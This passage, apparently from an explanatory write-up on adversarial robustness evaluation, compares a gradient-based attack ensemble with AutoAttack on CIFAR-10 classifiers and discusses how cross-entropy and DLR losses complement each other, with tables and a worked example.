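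Tripling the passes raised average optimality by about one point or less. Under L∞, the ensemble beats AutoAttack on most classifiers when compared by area, but loses on most at the usual budget, where it wins on one and ties on four. On five others, the ensemble has the better area, but AutoAttack has lower robust accuracy at the usual budget by only one or two images out of 1,000.

The area comparison is also less exact than its reported precision. AutoAttack doesn't return a smallest distance for each image, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. This makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is where the true curve is below a line, and stronger where the curve is above it. Under L∞, the two methods' scores often differ by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so these errors could change some of the results.

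For a single L∞ budget, AutoAttack remains a good choice. On one CIFAR-10 network, it lowered robust accuracy to 51.0% with an average of 5,074 passes, while the ensemble lowered it to 51.5% with 12,000. However, the ensemble's 12,000 passes give the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, while AutoAttack needs a new run for each budget. Under L2, the ensemble lowered robust accuracy at the usual budget by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack.

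The pool has only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it may give misleading results on defences that obscure gradients. AutoAttack includes Square, which uses no gradients. An optimality of 99.5% means that the ensemble comes close to the full pool, but both could miss the same adversarial images.

Curves for different defences cross as well. Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers with AutoAttack at ten L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved at least five places. A study that compares losses by how they rank defences would therefore need to fix the budget or range of budgets in advance.

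### What two losses add to each other

The greedy algorithm split APGDmin's passes between the two losses at every limit under L1, L2 and L∞, the three norms that APGDmin supports, although it could have assigned all the passes to one loss.

| Norm | Total passes | Cross-entropy version | DLR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4,000 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| L1 | 12,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| L2 | 4,000 | 500 | 1,100 |
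| L2 | 12,000 | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| L∞ | 4,000 | 800 | 2,400 |
| L∞ | 12,000 | 3,200 | 4,300 |

These figures include restarts and targeted runs. The remaining passes went to other attacks. Each version must have found some distances smaller than those already in the ensemble, because the algorithm accepts only changes that raise average optimality. This suggests that the losses complement each other, and that cross-entropy is worth running even where DLR gets more passes.

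The number of passes doesn't measure how strong a loss is. A loss that finds nearly all its best results in one short run and gains nothing from restarts would get few passes despite contributing a great deal. The algorithm also never removes a run, even if later additions make it redundant. And a second run with the same loss can find smaller distances just because it starts from a different point.

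An attack's value in an ensemble can be very different from its value alone. Suppose three losses produce these distances on four images.

| Loss | Distances | Average alone | Average combined with P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2.00 | – |
| Q | 1, 1, 3, 4 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| R | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

Q is the second-best loss alone, but combining it with P gives no improvement over P. Combining P with R halves the average distance, even though R is the worst loss alone. Someone with time for only one run should use P, and someone with time for two should use P and R.

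To measure how much cross-entropy and DLR complement each other, a researcher can compare three ensembles with the same total number of passes: one that uses only cross-entropy, one that uses only DLR, and one that splits its passes between them. The single-loss ensembles should use their extra passes for restarts. If the split ensemble still finds smaller perturbations, the gain comes from using different losses and not just from more attempts.
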